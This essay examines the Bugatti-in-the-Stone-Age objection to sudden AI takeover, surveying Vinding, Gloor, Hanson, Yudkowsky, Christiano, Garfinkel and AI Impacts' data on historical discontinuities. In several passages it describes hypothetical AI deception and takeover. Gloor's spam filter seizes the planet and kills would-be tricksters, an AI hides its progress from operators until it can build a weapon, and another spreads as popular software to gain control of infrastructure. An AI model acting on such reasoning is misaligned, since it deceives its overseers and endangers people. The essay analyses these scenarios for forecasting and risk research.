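# The Bugatti-in-the-Stone-Age objection: can AI jump from narrow tools to systems that dominate the world?

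## What is the Bugatti objection, and what would count as a jump?

The Bugatti-in-the-Stone-Age objection is aimed at scenarios in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes powerful enough to take control of the world while everybody else still has much weaker software. The objection is that advanced machines develop from long lines of earlier machines, so no such system will appear without many slightly weaker ones before it. In September 2018 the philosopher Magnus Vinding compared such a scenario to a Bugatti, a very fast sports car, appearing in the Stone Age. His *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* is a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay by the researcher Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

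If the objection is right, weaker versions will come first, and people can watch them fail, repair them and use them to build defences. If it is wrong, people may have to get a dangerous system right without having practised on a nearly dangerous one.

### Narrow tools, general systems and takeoff

A spam filter is a standard example of narrow AI, meaning a system that does one kind of task. It estimates how likely an email is to be junk, then either moves it to a folder or lets it through. A filter can become extremely good at this and remain useless for everything else, just as a chess program can beat the world champion and be unable to drive a car.

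Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can, at a similar level or better. This is one of several definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight. Some require a system to do most economically valuable work, or most human professions as well as a typical human does. A stricter one requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another scores systems across ten cognitive domains, and on that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 gets 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 gets 57 percent. So a system can be roughly halfway to AGI, which doesn't quite fit a picture with narrow tools on one side, AGI on the other and nothing in between.

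Superintelligence goes further and means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition covers thinking but not power. Gloor defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Vinding objects that this conflates cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals, which for people also depends on engines, power stations and supply chains. A machine could beat everyone at every mental task and still have few means to act, so the claim that superior thinking brings control of the world needs separate support.

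Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinding finds this term unclear too, and he has a point. Computers passed humans at arithmetic decades ago, and he expects them to pass humans at more and more tasks before any machine can do virtually all of them. On that view, AI doesn't reach human level at any single moment, and the start of a takeoff is spread over several years.

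### Gloor's spam filter and Vinding's reply

The spam filter story comes from a part of Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk essay that deals with goals. He wanted to show that a very intelligent system need not adopt human morality, because extra intelligence gives a system more power to pursue its goals without changing those goals. In what he called a "silly example", spam producers and companies that sell spam filters get into an arms race, until the filter side builds a superintelligent AI whose sole objective is to minimise spam. The AI could try reasoning with people about the harm spam does, but this would backfire because some people are trolls. It concludes that the safest course is to take control of the planet and kill everything that could possibly trick its filter.

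In one short sentence between the set-up and the takeover, Gloor writes that the AI would have "more strategies at its disposal than normal spam filters". Vinding responds by asking how many more, and where such a "large jump in capabilities" over earlier filters is supposed to come from. He writes that what Gloor hints at "seems akin to the sudden emergence of a Bugatti in the Stone Age", and he does not find it credible. Gloor, not Vinding, introduced the contrast between an ordinary filter and a world-conquering one.

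The reply doesn't address Gloor's main point. Gloor assumed a superintelligence in order to discuss what it would want, which doesn't require believing that a filter company will ever build one. He also wasn't forecasting a sudden arrival. Earlier in the essay, when discussing speed, he called the arguments for an intelligence explosion "speculative". An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which AI does the work that makes the next AI better, and each round takes less time than the one before. Gloor thought the transition could plausibly take less than a year, but also several years or even decades.

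Still, the silly example does describe one software company going from email filters to world domination in what looks like a single engineering project, and Vinding doubts that this could happen. Just before the Bugatti line, he writes that a single team is unlikely to build something much more competent across the board than the systems of competing teams, let alone those of the rest of the economy combined. Later in the critique, he responds to Gloor's warning that researchers must get a superintelligent system's goals right on the first try by asking how a system that capable could emerge without a lot of slightly less competent test models. That question is the plainest form of his objection and a better guide to his view than the Bugatti comparison.

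Vinding also claims less than the Bugatti image suggests. He grants that AI has quickly gone from below human level to far above it in many single domains, such as the board game Go. His doubts are about breadth and control. He says that, on Gloor's reasoning, we should not assign a probability higher than, say, one in a thousand to a self-improving system overpowering civilisation, but he adds that small risks of terrible outcomes can still be worth worrying about. Although one in a thousand is a low probability for a forecast, it is rather high for the end of human control, so even a reader who accepts Vinding's estimate still has to consider how seriously to take the risk.

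### Is it hyperbole?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the Bugatti line in a footnote and call it "hyperbole" without giving a reason. The footnote belongs to a passage on people who doubt that supercomputers and other technologies will keep accelerating, and they present the line as a remark about competition. That reading has some basis, since Vinding mentions competing teams a few lines earlier. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy never mention spam filters or the gap between one version of a system and the next, which is what the line is about.

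They make other mistakes about Vinding. They cite him for the claim that a takeoff of ten or twenty years would still be short in practical terms, but the claim is Gloor's, and Vinding quoted it to dispute the passage around it. They also cite him for an "assumption of linearity". Linear growth adds the same amount every year, whereas Vinding writes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades. He expects "gradual, slightly declining growth" to continue, by which he means a percentage growth rate that falls slightly over time. Such growth is gradual but not linear, so an argument against linear progress does not refute his view.

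Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do engage with some of what he wrote. They report his doubts about the "first try" and reply that developers may be unable to test an artificial brain properly without building it, switching it on and releasing it into the world. This is a serious worry about testing, but it doesn't explain how developers would build such a brain without having built weaker ones first.

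They are probably right that the image exaggerates. Stone Age people had no metalworking, let alone petrol or machine tools, whereas the software companies of 2018 had data centres and decades of research on learning algorithms. The distance from a spam filter to AGI was surely shorter than the distance from a hand axe to a Bugatti. But Vinding could make the same argument with a jet airliner in 1900, because it depends on there being steps in between. We can't tell from the image how many steps there are or how long each one takes.

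### The argument in steps

Vinding never sets the objection out formally. A reasonable reconstruction, which also covers people who have made similar points in other words, goes like this:

1. Advanced technologies depend on many earlier ones.
2. AI is no exception.
3. So no AI system will come to dominate a world that otherwise has only narrow tools.
4. So scenarios that need such a system deserve little weight.

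Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it doesn't support much as it stands. A Bugatti depends on earlier technology in two ways. It needs ingredients, such as steel, rubber and refined fuel, and it also came after a long series of slower cars. Only the slower cars help the objection, because a society could have every ingredient but no weaker version of the finished product, and then the last step might be very large. The objection requires gradualism, the view that each powerful AI system will follow others only slightly weaker. The history of technology is the place to test this. If inventions have often leapt far ahead of everything before them, premise 1 is true only in the sense that inventions need ingredients, which doesn't support the objection.

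Premise 2 would fail if AI had some property that cars and aeroplanes lack. One candidate is a threshold effect, where a small change in a system causes a large change in what it can do. Some people think the human brain is an example. Another is a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that a better algorithm could use immediately. A spam filter's maker who found such an algorithm wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build a factory. A third candidate is recursive self-improvement, which could speed up the intermediate steps without skipping any.

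Step 3 can be challenged on two grounds. The record of AI since 2018 is direct evidence, since it shows whether general systems arrived by way of weaker ones. The word "dominate" also raises the question of power, because an AI would have to turn its lead in ability into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The question of power can also support the objection. Even if premises 1 and 2 were both false and a huge jump occurred, step 3 could still be true, because a machine that far ahead in thinking might still be unable to beat the combined resources of everyone else.

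Step 4 can fail even if all the steps above it hold, because many worrying scenarios do not involve a world of narrow tools. A takeover might come from one of many strong systems, or from several together, after years of visible progress. The condition is also out of date. Sarma and colleagues describe the leading models of early 2026 as competent in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, clearly unlike the narrow systems of the previous decade. Anyone who uses the objection now has to apply it to the gap between today's fairly general models and something much stronger, and that gap may or may not be smooth.

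### Fast, smooth, and where

Arguments about takeoff often mix up how fast progress is, how smooth it is, and whether it happens in one project or across the whole economy. The Bugatti image mixes them too, because the car appears suddenly, no earlier cars exist, and it is the only one.

The speed of a takeoff is how long it takes in clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

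Progress is smooth if the next system lies roughly where the earlier ones would lead you to expect. A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance that arrives at once but would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. Whether progress is smooth doesn't depend on how fast it is. A quantity that doubles every month grows smoothly, even though it increases 4,096-fold in a year. If a quantity that normally grows by 1 percent a year gains ten years' worth of growth in one day, that is a discontinuity, but the gain is only about 10.5 percent, which most people would not notice.

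Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, opens his influential essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration distributed across many. But sudden progress need not be confined to one project, and smooth progress need not be widespread. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which abilities improve quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly through the economy, so outsiders see little until a company decides to release something. That release could look to outsiders like a Bugatti appearing in the Stone Age, even if the engineers had seen each model improve only slightly on the one before.

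When AGI arrives is also a separate question from whether it arrives through a jump. Sarma and colleagues point out that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AGI arrives very early, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

### Counting a jump in years

One way to measure a jump is by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it delivered at once. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every two years and then suddenly rises 32-fold. That is five doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32), which would have taken ten years at the earlier rate. In general, if a quantity has been doubling every *T* years and then suddenly multiplies by *G*, the jump equals *T* × log₂(*G*) years of progress.

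The answer depends on the earlier trend as much as on the size of the gain. If the same quantity had been doubling every three months, the 32-fold rise would equal fifteen months of progress. It makes sense to measure against the trend because people plan around it, and a jump ten years ahead of the trend upsets their plans far more than a jump of one year.

The answer also depends on what one measures. Suppose a spam filter missed 2 percent of spam two years ago and misses 1 percent today, and a new version misses only 0.1 percent. The share of spam missed had been halving every two years, and the new version cuts it tenfold. That is about 3.3 halvings, or 6.6 years of progress. The share of spam caught had been rising by half a point a year, from 98 to 99 percent, and the new version adds 0.9 points. If that trend continued in a straight line, this gain would take 1.8 years. For the same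 filter, the two measures give answers that differ by a factor of more than three.

Both ways of counting are valid. Someone who runs a mail server will care about the messages the filter misses, while someone who wants a rough idea of whether filters work will be happy with the share caught. A claim about a jump in "capability" is therefore incomplete without a specific capability, a scale, and an earlier trend to compare it with.

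### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by growth in world economic output. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff counts as fast.

"Slow" is a strange word for doubling in four years, which means growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, which is closer to what the world is used to, doubling takes more than 23 years. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms, so two people who expect the same future can use different labels for it.

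The test extends to other time spans if we ask whether output ever doubles in some number of years before it has doubled over a period four times as long. AI Impacts searched the history of world output and found very few cases: one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates for those periods are rough, but a fast takeoff in this sense would be very unusual.

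*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could feel. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
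| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. It grew by 98 percent over the previous four years, and ordinary growth in human output, which the table leaves out, brings that past a full doubling. So this takeoff counts as slow under the test. Yet within about four years, the economy went from unremarkable growth to doubling in a single year, without any jump. AI output tripled every year, so its discontinuity, measured in years of earlier progress, is zero.

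The same arithmetic shows a limitation of Christiano's test, which is that it partly measures speed. If AI output quadruples each year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from half of human output to twice human output, which takes the total from 1.5 to 3 times human output. In the four years before that, the total grows by only about 50 percent, and ordinary human growth is too slow to bring that up to a doubling. This takeoff fails the test and counts as fast, although its curve is as smooth as the other one. A fast result therefore doesn't show that anyone skipped a step, and it would leave Vinding's question about the missing test models open.

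Slow growth in output does not rule out a jump in ability, because output measures what people do with AI. Sarma and colleagues note that economic measures can diverge from measures of ability if abilities grow quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. A company could make the equivalent of ten years' progress in one step and keep the system in-house for a while, and that year's growth figures would look normal.

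## Why do critics expect abilities to grow in small steps?

People accept gradualism for different reasons. Some argue from the nature of minds, some from how engineers build large systems, and others from what investors will pay for. A reply that weakens one of these arguments often doesn't affect the others.

### Vinding on two meanings of "intelligence"

Vinding's case for small steps rests largely on his complaint that Gloor conflates thinking with achieving goals. He suspects people of switching between these two meanings of intelligence. They argue, plausibly, that software could soon become far better at thinking, then conclude that it could soon become far better at everything, because they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. To separate the two meanings, he imagines that everybody wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster, and they would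 have no more energy to run them. They could improve their technology more quickly, but they would still have to dig up materials and build things within physical limits.

This separates a jump in thinking from a jump in power, but it doesn't rule out a machine that suddenly outthinks everyone and then needs a few years to build what it wants. Vinding argues separately against such a machine. He writes that human minds are modular and many-faceted, and he finds it highly doubtful that any system will suddenly have all their abilities at once. He also doubts that a single scale can rank very different minds, since some animals beat humans at cognitive tasks such as echolocation and long-distance navigation.

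Gloor had already given a reason to think that skills might arrive together. He points to the "g factor", a statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation in performance across different mental tasks, in other animals as well as people. If many skills share an underlying cause, improving it would improve them all. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores would also rise and fall together if minds had many separate modules and most tasks used a lot of them. But even if skills are separate, one learning procedure can produce several of them together.

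AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, did this on a small scale. Given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), it became superhuman at each game in less than 24 hours of practice. Vinding replies that the day of practice followed decades of hardware development and years of work by many people on the algorithm. He adds, citing match scores, that AlphaZero was not vastly better than earlier programs.

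The Elo rating system used in chess gives a rough idea of how large these gaps were. If a player scores a fraction *s* of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win, the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | about 100 points |
| Go | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | about 70 points |
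| Shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | about 400 points |

Gaps of 70 or 100 points are ordinary between two tournament players, and the chess figure is probably too high because, as Vinding notes, AlphaZero's opponent, the program Stockfish, was a year-old version running on hardware that didn't suit it. The chess and Go scores therefore support Vinding, but the shogi score supports him less. Gloor had also mentioned that AlphaGo Zero, a slightly earlier DeepMind program, beat an already superhuman predecessor by 100 games to nil. Vinding doesn't address that result in his reply.

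Only the narrow wins over earlier programs show that a nearly equal system came first. The decades of progress in hardware and algorithms supplied ingredients, like a Bugatti's steel and rubber, rather than slower cars. Vinding even writes that the algorithm was let loose on the hardware to reach its "dormant potential", which is close to what people who expect jumps mean by a hardware overhang.

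### Hanson on getting the details right

The economist Robin Hanson argued for small steps ten years before Vinding. In late 2008, he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

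In a summary of his position reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky says that "fast" means weeks or hours, and that the resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around. Hanson also expects AI to transform the economy, but over a longer period and with far more people involved. In a passage in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he extrapolates from earlier economic transitions and gets roughly a decade for the next one, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal AI systems with the wrong goals.

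Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, earlier than almost anyone else, and was using its own tools to improve them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over much of anything. Hanson doubts that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped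 Engelbart much. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and that those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to AI. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes a later post in which Hanson looks back on nine years as an AI researcher. In that time he never saw one architecture (the overall design of a system) do hugely better than other reasonable ones. Getting many details right mattered much more. To become far better at learning, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and he expects the same of innovations in intelligence.

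Yudkowsky accepted much of this about ordinary tools. In a comment on one of the 2008 posts, he emphasized how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better computer mouse doesn't make its designer much cleverer, but an AI that gets better at designing AI can do the next round of design itself. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human tool teams do.

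Yudkowsky later responded to the point about details with the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a written debate over Christiano's essay on takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he grants that one could find precedents for the program's many pieces scattered around the field. But he says that only DeepMind knew how to put them together, and that the result shocked protein researchers. If so, one team can still collect all the details even if Hanson is right about how many there are.

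A learning system also doesn't need people to supply each detail by hand. Engineers train modern neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's errors. Yudkowsky describes it as absorbing shallow patterns far faster than evolution can write genes, so that a single network can cover many subjects. Hanson stopped working as an AI researcher in the 1990s, when programmers wrote much more of a system's knowledge themselves.

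This weakens the argument from detail quite a lot but doesn't defeat it. Training on huge amounts of data takes a huge amount of hardware, and Tomasik points out that hardware generally grows steadily. The tiny team that both men had in mind in 2008 now looks unlikely to win. A large company that can afford the hardware could still get well ahead, and Hanson's argument applies less to that case.

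### Christiano on profitable precursors

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Because machine learning advanced faster than brain copying, Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), treats Christiano as the main gradualist of the later debate. Christiano relies mostly on incentives, so he doesn't need a theory of modules or details.

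Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly less powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That weaker AI would still be enormously valuable. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have spent half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits in the meantime. Christiano makes the same argument about military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier on an AI that gave a fairly large advantage, and used it to take the owner's property.

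Competition should also use up the easy gains. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano says that people can improve something more easily if nobody has spent much on it before. He would explain fast progress in Go this way, because a large team at DeepMind took over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected something more like trillions before the decisive period. A laboratory at that point would be competing with an industry that had already tried the easy improvements. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

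Yudkowsky doesn't deny that companies might make money along the way. He says someone may sell a superhuman translator for six months before a stronger system kills everyone. But he doubts that anybody could sell a product that "merely" transforms the world, because officials would hold it up. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when most of the delay comes from other procedures, and perfect translation would not abolish the laws that restrict trade and migration. He also thinks that an AI able to push through such obstacles quickly would be dangerous to run at all, so a sensible owner would not run it. The six months of profit therefore assume an AI that its owner can easily control.

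These are good reasons to doubt that the weaker system would show up in the economic statistics, but they give less reason to doubt that anyone would build it. A company can use an AI for its own research without an official's approval, and investors will invest for profits they only expect. Christiano expected the trillions to come largely from hopes of future profit. His argument therefore better supports the claim that slightly weaker systems would exist than the claim that they would have a large effect on everyone else.

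### Tomasik on early products

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view. A friend changed his mind in early 2014 by pointing out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. Tomasik illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that would be ideal at any task. Most AI researchers think it useless in practice because it would need an astronomical amount of computation. Even someone who found the perfect algorithm would have to add hardware and invent approximations to make it usable. Tomasik expects that work to go slowly, even inside a secret government project.

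Tomasik also takes up J. Storrs Hall's point that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself alone would have to outpace the whole world economy. It would do much better to specialise and sell its services, as most people do. Tomasik expects partial systems to go on sale early. He compares imagining human-level AI in today's world to imagining a Tyrannosaurus in a modern city, where it would be as out of place as a Bugatti in the Stone Age. On this view, people who picture a powerful AI among today's software forget that the surroundings will have changed by the time it exists.

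But selling an AI early can also help it spread, as Tomasik concedes. He writes that becoming a useful program that lots of people want to install seems a pretty good way for an AI to distribute itself, and that it might later find a way to take over. He thinks an AI of only human-level ability that could copy itself across the internet might gain control of infrastructure without explosive self-improvement, and he finds such scenarios more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence. So a person can accept his whole case for gradual progress and still worry about a takeover.

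Yudkowsky also objects that products lag behind prototypes. He expects the decisive system to be a research prototype much more advanced than anything on sale at the time, so the public would have had practice only with the older products.

### Garfinkel on the "brain in a box"

All these critics are arguing against a picture of AI development that its supporters don't always spell out. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to do so in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel favours more work on AI safety and at first found the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky convincing. After studying them more closely, he came to think that many of them assume a particular run-up to AGI, which he calls the "brain in a box" scenario, a term he borrows from Yudkowsky.

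In this scenario, AI consists for some time of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images, which don't change the world much. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system emerges that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Gloor's spam filter story describes nearly the same situation.

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes a sudden jump to AGI ("sudden emergence") from a later leap from AGI to something far stronger (an "explosive aftermath"). Someone can believe in either without the other. AI systems might improve gradually until they reach AGI, and an explosion might still follow, so evidence of smooth progress so far bears directly only on sudden emergence.

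Garfinkel's main alternative to a sudden jump is a "smooth expansion". Each year AI systems can do a few more of the tasks that people do, and individual systems become more general and work more independently over longer periods. The first system that can do everything a person can may already be far better than people at most of those things, and may exist alongside many other very capable systems. In another future, which he takes from his colleague Eric Drexler, very general systems never matter much, because specialised ones are easier to build and often work better. Garfinkel thinks the most likely outcome may be an odd mixture that is hard to describe.

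A smooth expansion would probably let people see mild versions of a safety problem before severe ones, since moderately important systems would fail in ways that didn't destroy the world. Garfinkel does not claim that people would respond well to these warnings. He mentions climate change, which people have seen coming and still don't handle adequately.

Søren Elverlin answered Garfinkel in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (2020). He mainly argues that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises do not appear in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. He blames the interview format, in which a speaker can't easily qualify each claim carefully or point to the exact passage under discussion. The post doesn't list the arguments in question, but Elverlin covers them in 80 minutes of video. Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview,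 replied that Garfinkel had also set out some of his arguments in writing.

If Elverlin is right, Garfinkel was unfair to some authors. That matters for the history of the debate, but less for whether a brain in a box is likely. Yudkowsky did expect such a scenario. A year later, in an exchange with Christiano, he said his main expectation was that economic growth would stay near 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died. He allowed for impressive earlier systems, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3, but he didn't expect them to transform society first.

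Elverlin's second point is that when Lempel asked Garfinkel to suppose that programming AI was one of the things narrow systems did well, Garfinkel answered broadly about science. I would give this point more weight if it came with more detail.

Skill at programming AI could speed up progress in every other skill. A narrow system with that skill might greatly shorten the smooth expansion of abilities that critics expect, even if no general system existed yet.

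### How close, how visible and how early?

These arguments all conclude that people will get useful practice on weaker systems because those systems will come first. Yudkowsky disputes that inference. He says an earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 insights that a later one needs without having 95 percent of its ability. A pile of uranium almost sustained a chain reaction before the first nuclear reactor did, but only about an hour before. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower.

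Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are weaker. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. But a shop that is only slightly better than its rivals can win most of the customers, so a small gap in ability can produce a huge gap in market value. He also cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go world champion, as a break in the trend. Christiano disputes this, and in a further discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky a few days later, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

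Smooth growth in ability can also have sudden effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but people outside the field would have little reason to pay attention to the first.

An AI might also hide its progress. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95 percent of what it is doing would attempt nothing, because its operators would catch it, whereas one able to conceal everything could act. In a similar case, Alexander imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and must reach 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for the year this takes, so observers would see progress slow down just before the disaster.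 Garfinkel expects early, mild failures, which partly answers this concern, because clumsier deceivers should come first and some of them should get caught. Yudkowsky replies that operators may see an AI avoiding bad behaviour and be pleased with it, or may recognise the problem and be unable to fix it.

The time between one system and the next is also unknown. Christiano expects years between AI that produces 50 percent annual growth and AI that produces 100 percent, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that progress could be continuous even if the gap were much shorter.

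Christiano's best answer is that people usually build the first working version of a technology somewhat before it would be a really big deal, and then improve it gradually. He and Yudkowsky applied this idea to Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant. Yudkowsky thought Codex had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a radically better demonstration than its predecessors but still not useful, which is what he would expect of a first version.

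Yudkowsky then asked whether programs that write simple games and predict protein shapes would count as the promised precursors, so that an explosion could now follow. Christiano said no. He meant an AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, and he agreed that he would have been wrong if no such system came first. Vinding sets no comparable condition for his "slightly less competent" test models. A model finished last week would qualify, and so would one that millions of people had used for a year, but only the second would give anyone much time to prepare.

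## How often has a technology leapt far ahead of its trend?

Cars, the technology in Vinding's comparison, are a good example of gradual progress. In December 1898 Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat set the first recognised land speed record for cars, driving an electric car at 63 km/h near Paris. According to *Already Broken*, a magazine article about speed records, that was barely faster than a galloping horse and much slower than the best locomotives of the time. The Bugatti Veyron reached 407 km/h in 2005, after a long line of other fast cars.

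| Year | Car | Type | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Jeantaud | Electric record car | 63 |
| 1899 | La Jamais Contente | Electric record car | 106 |
| 1904 | Gobron-Brillié | Petrol racing car | 167 |
| 1927 | Sunbeam 1000 hp | Record car with two aircraft engines | 328 |
| 1932 | Blue Bird | Record car with an aircraft engine | 409 |
| 1949 | Jaguar XK120 | Road car | 201 |
| 1967 | Lamborghini Miura | Road car | 275 |
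| 1993 | McLaren F1 | Road car | 356 |
| 1998 | Dauer 962 Le Mans | Road car | 405 |
| 2005 | Bugatti Veyron | Road car | 407 |

Malcolm Campbell drove Blue Bird slightly faster than the Veyron 73 years earlier. Even among cars sold to the public, the Veyron was close to its predecessors. Bugatti's *407 km/h* calls it the first series production car to pass 400 km/h, but the Dauer, a road-legal version of a Porsche racing car, had already done so on the same German test track. If we leave out the Dauer because its maker built so few, the fastest road cars gained about 3.5 km/h a year between the Jaguar and the McLaren. That trend would have reached 398 km/h in 2005, so the Veyron was about two and a half years ahead of it, though it was behind the trend if we include the Dauer.

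The Veyron also needed many ingredients. According to Bugatti's *The Realization of an Intractable Dream* (2025), it had a carbon fibre body structure, an aluminium chassis, four turbochargers and ten radiators. No existing tyre could cope with the speed, and a supplier took five years to develop one. The driver needed a smooth test track almost nine kilometres long. The car also depended on oil refineries, rubber and steel works, chemical plants, and power stations large enough to supply aluminium smelters. Without these industries, a Stone Age inventor with a complete set of drawings could not have made even one of its tyres.

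The outright land speed record shows that gradual progress can still be fast, though. Between October 1964 and November 1965, drivers of jet cars raised it from 665 to 967 km/h, a gain that would have taken 33 years at the average rate since 1898. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no jump of more than ten years when it treated the whole series as one straight line. The gain came in several steps, and the largest, 93 km/h in two days, was worth about nine years. When the paper split the series into shorter trends, it found four jumps of 12 to 25 years.

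### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

Cars are only one technology, and Vinding chose them as an illustration. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues last updated substantially in 2020, covers many more. They started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and asked other people for suggestions. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project was offering $50 to $500 for strong examples.

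For each candidate, the researchers chose a measure to track over time, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They counted each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as in the spam filter example, but subtracted the time since the previous data point. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

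They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress on the earlier trend, and robust if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of that trend. The second test matters because old data are often sparse. Figures for book production, for instance, come only once every 50 or 100 years, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the trend by accident.

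Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had a large jump that was also robust. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, they treat these rates as rough upper limits for technology in general. But they followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed a few jumps.

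One event can show up in several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces all the large, robust jumps to ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
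| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
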